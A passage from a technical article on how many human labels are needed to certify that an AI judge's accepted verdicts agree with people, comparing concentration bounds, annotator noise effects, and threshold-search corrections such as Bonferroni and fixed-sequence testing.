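1.1^75 × 0.9^25 = 91,

which is well above 20. With the same mix, 68 pairs would have been enough:

| Bound | Pairs needed in the example |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 248 |
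| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 160 |
| Betting, constant stake of 1 | 68 |

A stake of 1 works well here because no loss exceeds 0.2, but at that stake a single loss of 1 would cut the wealth by 90%. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the stake as labels come in, raising it when the variance so far is low. For each setting, they compared the bounds on a million simulated samples of 100 to 10,000 observations each. The betting bound gave the tightest limits for every graded distribution they tried.

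For yes-or-no losses, Hoeffding–Bentkus was more often the tighter of the two. This is expected because, on agree-or-disagree labels, the best constant stake in hindsight is (α − r)/(α(1 − α)), which gives a final wealth of exactly exp(m h(r, α)). A constant stake therefore cannot do better than relative-entropy Hoeffding, which needs 180 labels at an observed rate of 5%.

Even on agree-or-disagree labels, betting has the advantage that the developer can check the wealth after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20, because Ville's inequality covers the wealth's whole path. Stopping early in this way with the exact test would raise the failure probability above δ. However, the developer can't rearrange the labels afterwards to find an order that passes.

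The graded example needs fewer pairs than agree-or-disagree labels would, but more human judgements. Five people on each of 68 pairs give 340 judgements. If the developer instead asked one randomly chosen person about each pair, the labels would be agree-or-disagree with the same true average, and the exact bound would need 120 judgements at an observed rate of 5%. Graded labels make most sense when pairs are scarce, or when the developer already has several judgements for each one.

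### What happens on language-model data

Wang and colleagues compared the exact bound with simple Hoeffding for question-answering language models that abstain when uncertain. They ran five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. In each of 100 trials, they used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 0.05. As the theory predicts, error rates on the test questions were just below the target with the exact bound and further below it with Hoeffding.

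One of their results seems to contradict the theory. On CommonsenseQA, with Vicuna-13B and a tolerated error rate of 25%, they report that the Hoeffding version kept 92% of the correct answers and the exact version only 79%. But on the same calibration data, Hoeffding's upper limit is never below the exact one, so the Hoeffding version can't accept an answer that the exact version rejects.

This is because they recorded the share of correct answers kept as zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeded 25%. The exact version must have scored zero in at least 13 of the 100 trials for this reason. That doesn't violate the guarantee, which limits the true error rate and not the rate in a finite test set. When the calibration and test sets are the same size, a threshold that only just passes at 95% confidence should have a test error rate above the target about 12% of the time. The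 scoring therefore favors Hoeffding because it is more cautious than the guarantee requires.

The Hoeffding and exact bounds also differ little with this much data. With all 5,478 calibration questions accepted, Hoeffding requires an observed error rate at least 1.7 percentage points below the 25% target, while the exact bound requires one about 1.0 point below it.

The choice of bound matters more in small samples. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compares the bounds on a small text classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant. The MASSIVE dataset had 549 calibration examples and NyayaBench had 134. All four methods in the table tested the thresholds in a fixed order, with δ = 0.1.

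| Coverage | MASSIVE, α = 0.05 | MASSIVE, α = 0.1 | NyayaBench, α = 0.1 | NyayaBench, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 51.5% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 67.3% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 23.3% |
| Exact binomial | 83.9% | 100% | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Betting | 83.9% | 96.0% | 18.5% | 41.1% |

These coverage figures would not apply to an AI judge, because Basu limits the share of all requests that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong. This is weaker than a limit on R(λ): at 18.5% coverage, a 10% limit would allow more than half of the accepted answers to be wrong. The ranking of the bounds is more informative, although it comes from a single split of each dataset.

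At α = 0.01 on MASSIVE, the exact bound accepted 48.5% of requests and the betting bound only 6.0%, although Basu also writes that the betting bound is provably tighter. For yes-or-no losses, the Neyman–Pearson lemma rules out any large advantage for betting at a given threshold, because betting can gain only from the slack that the exact test leaves when k must be a whole number. Betting's higher coverage on NyayaBench at α = 0.2 may therefore be due to chance.

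Kotte ran a larger comparison that includes graded losses, such as the share of fields a model gets wrong when it extracts structured data from text. It covers 716 cases, made up of 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score at four tolerated error rates from 5% to 20%, with δ = 0.1. Simple Hoeffding certified a threshold in 51 cases, empirical Bernstein in 72, betting in 80 and Hoeffding–Bentkus in 94. Across five random splits, 6 of the 479 Hoeffding–Bentkus certificates (1.3%) failed on the test data, well below the 10% allowed.

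Kotte's betting test was unusually strict, so this comparison doesn't show that Hoeffding–Bentkus is better than betting for graded losses. The wealth had to reach 1/δ in each of 22 orderings of the labels, and the stake could not exceed one half. At α = 0.1, that cap limits growth to 5% per label. With no bet on the first label, even a perfect sample needs 49 labels to pass, compared with 22 for Hoeffding–Bentkus. Kotte's version of simple Hoeffding was also slightly stricter than necessary, because it used ln(2/δ) where ln(1/δ) is enough.

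Empirical Bernstein's advantage over Hoeffding also depended on the target. At a tolerated error rate of 30%, it certified 35 of the 179 combinations, while Hoeffding certified 42. Looser targets let in high-variance tasks, where the extra term in the Bernstein bound is larger than the saving from using the observed variance.

In the 51 cases where the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds all certified a threshold, average coverage was 92.4%, 93.1% and 93.8%, respectively. In this experiment, the choice of bound mostly affected whether a threshold was certified, and had little effect on coverage when one was.

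## How do coverage and annotator noise set the total number of labels?

The counts so far include only accepted items and assume one human label per item. A real budget may also have to cover labels on items the judge declines and judgments from several people on each item. Under the exact bound, a developer who wants to certify 90% agreement at 90% confidence, with an 80% chance of passing if the true disagreement rate is 5%, needs labels on 128 accepted items. If the judge accepts 60% of items and the developer chooses items to label at random, the developer needs to label about 240 items, which takes 720 judgments with three people per item. If the judge scores the items first and the developer labels only those it accepts, the totals fall to 128 items and 384 judgments.

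### Dividing by coverage

With random labelling, getting m accepted labels at coverage c takes n ≈ m / c labels in total, so 128 accepted labels at 60% coverage take 214. The accepted count varies, following Bin(n, c) with mean nc and standard deviation √(nc(1 − c)). For 214 labels at 60% coverage, the mean is 128.4 and the standard deviation is 7.2, so the developer gets fewer than 128 accepted labels about 45% of the time. The test then allows at most 7 disagreements instead of 8. Averaged over all possible accepted counts, a judge with a true disagreement rate of 5% passes 76% of the time.

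About 240 labels bring average power back to 80%. The expected number of accepted labels is then 144, one eighth more than 128, and roughly the same allowance works at lower coverage. A more cautious developer could collect 275 labels, which gives a 95% chance of at least 152 accepted labels. With 152 or more, power never drops below 80%.

| Coverage | Labels without slack | Labels for an 80% chance of passing | Labels if scored first |
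|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 214 | 240 | 128 |
| 40% | 320 | 360 | 128 |
| 10% | 1,280 | 1,440 | 128 |

Coverage also depends on the agreement target. In Jung and colleagues' test on unfamiliar models, the judges covered 72.1% of pairs at an 80% target and 31.8% at a 90% target. Getting one label on an accepted pair would therefore take an average of 1.4 labels on randomly drawn pairs at the 80% target and 3.1 at the 90% target.

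### Scoring first and labelling above a floor

The confidence score doesn't depend on any human label, so the developer can run the judge first, set aside every item that scores below the threshold, and buy labels for a random sample of the rest. The binomial calculation is unchanged because these items are random draws from the accepted population, as the accepted items in a random sample of all items would be. The developer can also choose an m at a peak of the sawtooth. Together, these steps save 112 of the 240 labels at 60% coverage and 1,312 of 1,440 at 10% coverage.

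Judge calls cost much less than human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of labelling a short social media comment at $0.001 with GPT-5.2 and $0.083 with a person. The developer only has to run the judge on enough items to find 128 that pass the threshold, and will usually want verdicts on the whole pool anyway.

If the developer is considering several thresholds, the lowest one serves as the floor, and stricter thresholds get fewer labels. Suppose the floor accepts 60% of items and a stricter threshold accepts 40%. Of 128 labels collected above the floor, about 85 will also be above the stricter threshold, which can then pass with at most 4 disagreements. To get about 128 labels above the stricter threshold, the developer needs 192 above the floor.

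Because this method collects no labels below the floor, the developer can't tell whether a lower threshold would have passed, how often the judge agrees with people overall, or whether the confidence score separates good verdicts from bad ones. If people almost never disagree with the judge above the floor, the floor was probably too high, but only labels from the band below it can confirm that.

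A confidence threshold still needs a valid bound, even when the labels are drawn from the right place. Database researchers face a similar problem when a cheap model processes the records it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. According to *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), developers usually set these thresholds from small samples, and some existing methods often delivered precision below 65% when the user asked for 90%.

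### Items and judgments

If the human label is a majority vote, each item takes several judgments. Jung and colleagues collected three to five for each of 600 chat comparisons, or 1,800 to 3,000 judgments. Stating budgets in judgments is safer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) does this, counting 100 sentences with five annotators each as 500 judgments.

The cost of a judgment depends mostly on how much there is to read. The $0.083 for a short comment covers about 25 seconds of work at £9 an hour. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers took 129 seconds to mark passages in one generated text, which cost about $0.50. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for choosing the better of two long answers to a difficult question. At the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid, each of those judgments would cost $1.75.

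| Task | Cost per judgment | 128 items, one person each | 128 items, five people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comment | $0.083 | $11 | $53 |
| Marking passages in a text | $0.50 | $64 | $320 |
| Comparing two long answers | $1.75 | $223 | $1,117 |

The last row is the most relevant because comparing long answers is closest to what an AI judge does. Specialists in medicine or law would cost far more than $15 an hour.

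People disagree with each other often enough that one person's judgment is an unreliable guide to the majority's. In *TaP* (2025), pairs of annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, with ties allowed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a second set of human labels matched the original 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. People also disagree with themselves. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of them.

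Some datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their creators removed disagreement first. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of rated answers for training models, researchers collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and removed unreliable annotators. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), reached 0.843 by also dropping the comparisons with the widest spread of opinion.

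Removing contested items may be sensible for training data, but a developer shouldn't do it to a calibration set, because the remaining items would no longer be a random sample of what the judge accepts. The certificate would cover only items on which people agree, while the judge would still accept contested ones.

### What one annotator's noise does to the count

Suppose the judge's verdict differs from the majority view on 5% of accepted items, where the majority is that of everyone who might have been asked. Suppose also that a single annotator differs from the majority on 5% of items, independently of the judge. With only two possible answers, the judge and the annotator disagree when exactly one of them departs from the majority. If e is the annotator's rate, the measured disagreement rate is

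R + e − 2Re = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 9.5%.

The margin below the 10% limit shrinks from 5 points to half a point. Because the number of labels grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, the number of accepted labels needed rises from 128 to about 15,900. With slightly noisier annotators, certification becomes impossible. At e = 10%, for example, the measured rate is 14%, which is above the limit, so more labels would only make failure more certain.

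The test is still valid with single labels, but the certificate then limits how often the verdict differs from the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. This includes cases where they differ because the annotator disagrees with the majority. Two of the three datasets used by Jung and colleagues, ChatArena and Auto-J, have one annotation per item, so their certificates limit this kind of disagreement. For the summaries in the third, TL;DR, the human label is a majority vote.

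Asking more people to label each item brings the label closer to the majority view. Suppose the judge differs from the majority view on 5% of items, and each of three annotators independently does so 5% of the time. The annotators' vote is then wrong on 0.7% of items, and the measured disagreement between the judge and the vote is 5.7%. The table gives the number of accepted items and human judgments needed for this judge to have an 80% chance of passing.

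| People per item | Items, 5% noise | Judgments, 5% noise | Items, 10% noise | Judgments, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15,900 | about 15,900 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 175 | 525 | about 600 | about 1,800 |
| 5 | 140 | 700 | about 190 | about 940 |

Using three annotators per item requires the fewest judgments at 5% noise, and using five requires the fewest at 10%. The developer can reduce the total further by stopping work on each item as soon as the vote is decided. If the first two of three annotators agree, the third cannot change the result. At 5% noise, the first two agree on 90.5% of items, so 175 items take about 367 judgments instead of 525. At 10% noise, a vote of five takes 3.3 judgments on average to decide, which reduces the total from 940 judgments to about 630.

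These savings assume that annotators are equally reliable on every item, which is the best case for voting. If opinion on an item is split 55 to 45, a vote of five people picks the minority answer 41% of the time.

### Why research on comparing models recommends one label per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't Label Twice*. They prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label each for as many items as possible. In the data from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings were likewise more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

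If each label is correct with probability q, the expected gap between two classifiers shrinks from ε to (2q − 1)ε. With labels that are 95% correct, the gap keeps 90% of its size and the better classifier is still ahead. Extra items more than make up for the smaller gap. A certificate, however, compares the judge with a fixed limit instead of another classifier. Noise moves the measured rate towards or past that limit, and extra items don't correct the shift. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where the precise error rate matters more than the ranking.

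Even for comparisons, the best number of labels per item depends on the measure. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated model comparisons based on five datasets with several annotations per item. When models were scored by how often they matched the most common answer, one or very few labels per item usually gave the most reliable results. Measures that compare the full spread of human answers often did better with more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 responses per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. R(λ) depends only on whether the verdict matches the human label, so a developer who wants a certificate doesn't need that much detail about each item.

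### Testing the independence assumption

The noise calculation assumed that an annotator disagrees with the majority on 5% of items and that these disagreements are unrelated to the judge's mistakes. Jung and colleagues provide some evidence on both assumptions. They gave some chat comparisons to several annotators and measured the average share who agreed with the majority, which was 90.2% on items their judges accepted and 81.5% on items where the judges abstained.

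Noise on accepted items is therefore nearer 10% than 5%. Even 9.8% is probably too low, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Agreement between pairs of annotators gives a similar estimate. If two annotators agree 80% of the time and have the same independent noise rate, each departs from the majority on about 11% of items. At 9.8% noise, even a judge that always matched the majority would need about 100,000 accepted labels to certify 90% agreement with a single annotator.

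Independence is doubtful too. Jung's judges abstained more on the items that divided people, so the judge and the annotators seem to find the same items difficult. Without independence, the measured rate is

R + e − 2 × P(judge and annotator both differ from the majority).

Suppose the judge and the annotators are each wrong on 5% of items, but an annotator sides with the judge on 30% of the items the judge gets wrong. The probability that both are wrong is then 1.5% instead of 0.25%, the measured rate is 7%, and the requirement falls from 15,900 labels to about 400. It is unclear whether this much overlap is typical, since Jung and colleagues compared accepted items with abstentions, not correct verdicts with incorrect ones. At 9.8% annotator noise, annotators would need to side with the judge on nearly half of its mistakes before the measured rate fell below 10%.

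A developer could correct for annotator noise instead of collecting majority votes, but the correction fails if the annotators' mistakes overlap with the judge's. With 5% independent noise, 10% disagreement with the majority corresponds to 14% disagreement with a single annotator, so the developer could test single labels against a limit of 14%. That would take 238 judgments, fewer than any majority vote in the table. But suppose a judge differs from the majority on 15% of items, and annotators side with the judge on 30% of those. Its measured disagreement would be 11%, and it would pass the 14% test about half the time, although its disagreement with the majority is 5 points above the 10% limit. To certify agreement with the majority, a developer needs majority labels or solid evidence about how the mistakes overlap.

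### A different budget: estimating a model's average score

Much of the recent work on human labels for AI judges answers another question: how good is a model, on average, when a judge does most of the grading? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to measure two properties of the judge. One is its sensitivity, q₁, the share of correct answers it marks as correct. The other is its specificity, q₀, the share of incorrect answers it marks as incorrect. If the judge marks a share p of all answers as correct, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

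(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

No threshold is involved, and the judge can make many mistakes as long as the developer knows how often it makes each kind. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks half of a very large test set as correct. The corrected accuracy is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 33%. By the paper's variance formula, a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide takes about 880 human labels, split equally between correct and incorrect answers. The developer would do better without this judge, since labeling about 340 random answers gives the same width. With a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, that width takes only about 100 labels.

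Each model may need its own labels, at least until the developer has checked that the judge grades different models' answers equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In biology, the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

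*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to certification. It combines a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one, 100 and 10,000 in its main example, to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. This test is more powerful than one using human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. It can certify the model's failure rate, but it doesn't bound how often people disagree with the verdicts a judge accepts.

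Certifying a threshold and estimating an average score also require labels on different items. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has the judge rate every item and people rate a subsample, and recommends more human ratings where the judge's ratings are less predictable. Labelling only above a confidence floor leaves out the items where the judge is least sure, so those labels can't correct an average over the whole pool. A developer who wants both a certificate and an average score can label at random from the whole pool, which at 60% coverage means labelling 240 items instead of 128.

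## What does it cost to search over many thresholds?

A developer who tests 100 thresholds and keeps the best one needs at least 66 accepted labels to certify 90% agreement at 90% confidence, compared with 22 for a single threshold fixed in advance. If the judge's true disagreement rate is 5%, the number of accepted labels needed for an 80% chance of passing rises from 128 for the single threshold to 450 for the search. The extra labels are needed because each additional threshold tested raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck.

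### How luck accumulates

Suppose the confidence score doesn't predict whether people agree with the judge. They disagree with 11% of its verdicts at every threshold, so no threshold meets the target of 90% agreement. The developer has 100 labelled pairs that score at least 0.8, tries each pair's score as a threshold, and runs the exact test at 90% confidence each time.

The strictest threshold that can pass accepts the 22 highest-scoring pairs, and it passes by luck 0.89^22 = 7.7% of the time. The next threshold that can pass accepts the top 38 pairs. As with checking the results while labels come in, a second chance to pass raises the total probability of passing by luck, here to 10.9%, which is above the promised 10%.

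Further opportunities come at 52, 65, 78 and 91 pairs. The other 94 thresholds don't raise the chance that at least one bad threshold passes, because none of them can pass unless one of these six does. The table gives this chance, and its last column shows what it would be if the developer bought fresh labels for each test.

| Thresholds that can pass | Overlapping accepted sets | Fresh labels for each test |
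|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 14.6% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 16.6% | 33.1% |

Overlap halves the risk because the accepted sets are nested. The 38-pair test reuses the 22 labels from the failed first test, so it is less likely to pass by luck than a test on new labels. Testing all 100 thresholds is about as risky as running two or three separate tests. Overlap helps less when the developer compares different prompts or judges, because they make mistakes on different pairs. If 20 prompts were each tested on their own 22 labels, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 80%.

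The exact bound is still correct for each threshold taken alone. But the developer picks a threshold because its limit is low, which can happen by chance.

Developers who skip the bound and search on the observed disagreement rate miss their target much more often. With GPT-4 as the judge, Jung and colleagues picked the lowest threshold at which observed disagreement stayed under the target. This rule missed the agreement target in 52.5% of runs on summaries and 45.6% on chat comparisons. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated the same rule with 200 calibration items and a 5% target, and it missed in 49% to 73% of trials. Searching explains only some of these misses, because the rule is unreliable even at a single threshold.

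Picking the best of even a few settings can make it look more accurate than it is. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examined four confidence settings for an AI judge that predicts the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. On tests with statistically significant results, only one setting agreed with the outcomes clearly more often than chance. The paper warns that this setting may look good partly because it was the best of four.

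### The Bonferroni correction

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the developer tests K thresholds, each at a failure probability of δ/K, the chance that any bad one passes is at most K × δ/K = δ, however much the accepted sets overlap. This is the Bonferroni correction. The developer can then choose any threshold that passes, such as the one with the highest coverage.

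With no disagreements, a threshold now passes if (1 − α)^m ≤ δ/K, so the minimum is

m ≥ ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.1 and K = 100, this is 6.908/0.1054 = 65.6, so the developer needs 66 labels. The table also shows how many labels are needed to give a particular threshold an 80% chance of passing if its true disagreement rate is 5%.

| Thresholds tested | Minimum, no disagreements | 80% power, true rate 5% | Disagreements allowed at 80% power |
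|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 128 | 8 |
| 10 | 44 | 287 | 17 |
| 100 | 66 | 450 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 600 | 34 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of thresholds adds about 22 labels to the minimum and 150 to 163 to the planning figure. The increase is this small because the chance of passing by luck falls exponentially with the number of labels. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% has a 9.8% chance of showing no disagreements in 22 labels, so 22 more labels make a lucky pass about ten times less likely, which is enough to offset testing ten times as many thresholds.

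Badshah and colleagues search over far more candidates. Their judge has one threshold for verdicts from memory and another for verdicts after a web search. With about 1,000 calibration items, there can be a million pairs of thresholds. At δ = 0.05 and a 90% target, correcting for all million pairs raises the minimum number of labels from 29 to 160.

The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds, but it can still be too large because every one of those labels has to be on an accepted pair. Suppose the developer has 250 labeled pairs. If the developer fixes one threshold in advance and it accepts 20% of pairs, it has about 50 labels and can pass with one disagreement. If the developer searches over 100 thresholds, a threshold must accept at least 66 of the 250 pairs to pass, even if the judge is perfect on them. If the judge is reliable only on its most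 confident 20% of pairs, the developer ends up with no coverage.

In their simulations, Zhou and Wang treated each of the 200 calibration scores as a candidate threshold and divided δ = 0.1 by 200. The exact bound then needs 73 accepted items without an error for a 10% target and 149 for a 5% target. For a detector that was wrong on 10% of all items, average coverage was 54.5% at the 10% target and 0.8% at the 5% target. The simple Hoeffding bound certified nothing at either target, because even the 10% target requires more than 380 error-free items and the calibration set had only 200.

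The constant in front of the logarithm matters too. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies pairs of thresholds, and its proof requires an average of at least 32 × ln(32K/δ) accepted items for K pairs. For 100 pairs at δ = 0.1, that is 332 items, compared with 66 for the exact bound with a Bonferroni correction. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the certificate also guarantees a minimum acceptance rate.

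The number of extra labels needed for the search also stops being small if the rule is more flexible than a threshold. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study an auditor who wants to refute a vendor's claim that some acceptance rule meets a target. The auditor needs no Bonferroni correction, because at least one rule works if the claim is true, and the auditor rejects the claim only if every rule fails. But if a rule can accept up to K separate ranges of scores, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to K. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with K, so its logarithm grows in proportion to K.

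### What counts as a test

K has to count everything the developer might have selected, not just the thresholds for the final judge. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies image classifiers, combines 5 confidence scores, 21 thresholds and 3 sizes of calibration set, so it runs each of the 315 tests at level 0.05/315. For a 90% agreement target, that stricter level would raise the minimum from 29 labels to 84.

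Trying several agreement targets doesn't add to the number of tests, though. ShiftGuard has two risk targets but uses the same upper limit for both. If all 315 limits are valid at once, the developer can compare them with any number of targets.

Some published procedures omit the correction. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove their guarantee for K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K. But their published algorithm tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ, which the proof does not cover.

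Badshah and colleagues likewise prove their guarantee for one fixed pair of thresholds, then search over all pairs at the full δ for their main results. They report a Bonferroni version separately. In their experiments, the error rate on test items, averaged over 100 random splits, was at or below the target in every configuration. This is reassuring but doesn't confirm the 95% confidence level, because more than 5 of the splits could still exceed the target.

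### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, which they call selection with guaranteed risk. With 250 labels, it works like this:

1. Sort the labelled pairs by confidence score.
2. Divide δ by the number of steps, which is log₂ of the number of labels, rounded up. For 250 labels there are 8 steps.
3. Test the threshold in the middle of the list, which accepts 125 pairs, with the exact binomial bound at δ/8.
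4. If it passes, try a lower threshold that accepts 187 pairs. If it fails, try a higher one that accepts 63.
5. Keep halving the remaining range until the 8 steps are used up.

At α = δ = 0.1, the minimum is 42 labels, compared with 75 for a Bonferroni correction over all 250 thresholds. The saving depends on the disagreement rate rising steadily as the threshold falls. If the middle threshold fails because of a chance cluster of disagreements, the search never tests any lower threshold.

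The printed algorithm also returns the last threshold it tests, along with its upper limit, even if that threshold failed. A developer should instead keep the last threshold that passed.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof has a gap. It applies the exact bound to each of the 8 tests at δ/8 and adds up the failure probabilities. This would be correct if all 8 thresholds were fixed in advance, but only the first is. The second accepts either 187 or 63 pairs, depending on the labels. The bound fails at each of these two thresholds with probability at most δ/8, so it could in principle fail at the one the search reaches with probability up to 2δ/8. By the last step, the search could be at any of more than a hundred thresholds. A simple sum has to include all of them, which brings the minimum back to 75.

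The gap can be closed under two conditions. The candidate thresholds must be fixed in advance, and the true disagreement rate must never fall as the threshold is lowered. Consider the route the search would take if every good threshold passed and every bad one failed. This route doesn't depend on the labels. The search can leave it in two ways:

- A good threshold fails. The search then moves to stricter thresholds, which are also good, so it can't produce a false certificate.
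- A bad threshold passes. There are at most 8 bad thresholds on the route, and each passes with probability at most δ/8.

The total chance of a false certificate is therefore at most δ. The argument fails without the second condition, because a stricter threshold might be bad. This could happen if the judge is overconfident on some type of question, so that its highest-scoring verdicts are among its least accurate.

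### Other ways to search

For a fair comparison, suppose some threshold has 40% coverage and a true disagreement rate of 5%, but the developer doesn't know which threshold it is. The developer again wants to certify 90% agreement at 90% confidence, with an 80% chance that this threshold passes.

The simplest option is to test a coarse grid of thresholds, such as ten that accept 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of pairs. Setting them takes no labels, because the judge has already scored the unlabelled pairs. A grid of ten needs 287 accepted labels and a grid of 100 needs 450, but the coarser grid can miss the best threshold by up to 10 points of coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the Bonferroni correction wastes much of δ on a fine grid, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items and tend to pass or fail together. For this reason, Jung and colleagues avoid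 the correction and use fixed-sequence testing.

The developer can also choose the threshold on one labelled set and certify it on another. The second set had no influence on the choice, so the developer can test the threshold at the full δ with 128 accepted labels. If the first set has 250 labels, the total is 570 when the developer labels random pairs in the second set. The total falls to 378 if the developer labels only accepted pairs there, which is possible because the threshold is already known.

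The developer may pick a threshold on the first set that is too low to pass or higher than necessary. With 250 labels and 40% coverage, that set has about 100 accepted labels. An observed error rate based on so few typically misses a true rate of 5% by about 2 points. A shortlist reduces this risk. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) picks several candidates on the first set, then tests them on the second with a Bonferroni correction for only those candidates. With a shortlist of two, the second set needs 179 accepted labels instead of 128.

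The developer could also use a bound that holds at every threshold at once, however many there are. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far an observed share can be from the true share at any threshold. Let F be the share of all pairs that the judge accepts, and D the share that it accepts and people disagree with, so that R = D/F. If the developer spends half of δ on each share, both are within

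ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of their true values in the direction that matters, at every threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ. A threshold passes if the observed shares satisfy D + ε ≤ α(F − ε). Here F is 0.4 and D is 0.02, so ε can be at most 0.02/1.1, or 0.018. That takes 4,532 labels if the observed shares equal the true ones, and about 5,400 for an 80% chance of passing.

| Method | Accepted labels | Total labels at 40% coverage |
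|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 128 | 320 |
| Separate set of 250 for choosing | 100 + 128 | 570 |
| Grid of 10 | 287 | 718 |
| Selection with guaranteed risk, 10 steps | 287 | 718 |
| Grid of 100 | 450 | 1,125 |
| DKW bound over all thresholds | about 2,100 | about 5,400 |

The totals use average coverage and include no margin for an unlucky sample. The figure for selection with guaranteed risk also assumes that the search reaches the right threshold.

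The splitting method needs the fewest labels here if the developer chooses well, but its advantage over the grid of ten depends on how the developer collects the labels. If the developer labels only pairs above a floor that accepts 60% of the pool, the grid of ten needs about 431 labels in total, not far above the 378 for splitting.

Like simple Hoeffding, the DKW bound does badly because it doesn't use the fact that disagreements are rare, here only 2% of all pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed a more refined bound of this kind but found its practical performance "quite poor", because it has to hold at every threshold when the developer needs only one.

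Resampling methods can tighten simultaneous bounds by using the overlap between thresholds. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) simulates how the estimates at neighbouring thresholds rise and fall together, which can give much tighter limits than Bonferroni when the error rate changes smoothly. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) also uses the data to narrow the range of thresholds, then bounds the risk only within that range. But resampling relies on large-sample approximations, which are least reliable when the accepted set is small and contains only a few disagreements.

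## How does fixed-sequence testing avoid the cost of searching, and when does it fail?

Fixed-sequence testing saves labels because it tests each threshold in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. Suppose a judge's true disagreement rate is 2% at 10% coverage and rises by one point with each further tenth, reaching 5% at 40% coverage. The developer wants an 80% chance of certifying 90% agreement at 40% coverage, with 90% confidence. With ten thresholds, this takes 718 labels under a Bonferroni correction and 520 under fixed-sequence testing. Starting the sequence at 20% coverage instead of 10% reduces the number to about 390. But if the first threshold fails, the judge abstains on everything, and a first threshold with too few accepted labels always fails.

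### The procedure and its proof

The usual version starts with the strictest threshold:

1. List the thresholds from highest to lowest without looking at the calibration labels.
2. Test the first one with the exact binomial bound at the full δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one, also at the full δ. If it fails, stop.
4. Use the last threshold that passed. If none did, abstain on everything.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) traces the method to Bauer (1991), who wrote about clinical trials, and to Hsu and Berger (1999).

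Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds. Let λ* be the first threshold on the list whose true disagreement rate is above α. Testing stops at the first failure, so the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if λ* passes. The developer doesn't know which threshold is λ*, but the labels don't affect which one it is, so it passes with probability at most δ. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most δ, however many bad thresholds are on the list.

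For the judge that disagrees with people 11% of the time at every threshold, the uncorrected search falsely certified a threshold 16.6% of the time. Fixed-sequence testing that starts at the threshold with 22 accepted labels lowers this to 7.7%, which is the chance that the first threshold it tests passes.

Jung and colleagues use this procedure, but their printed proof leaves out the main step. It shows that the upper limit is valid at any single threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, then applies this to the threshold the procedure chose. After a search, that doesn't follow. The missing step is the argument about λ*. If λ̂ is the chosen threshold, then

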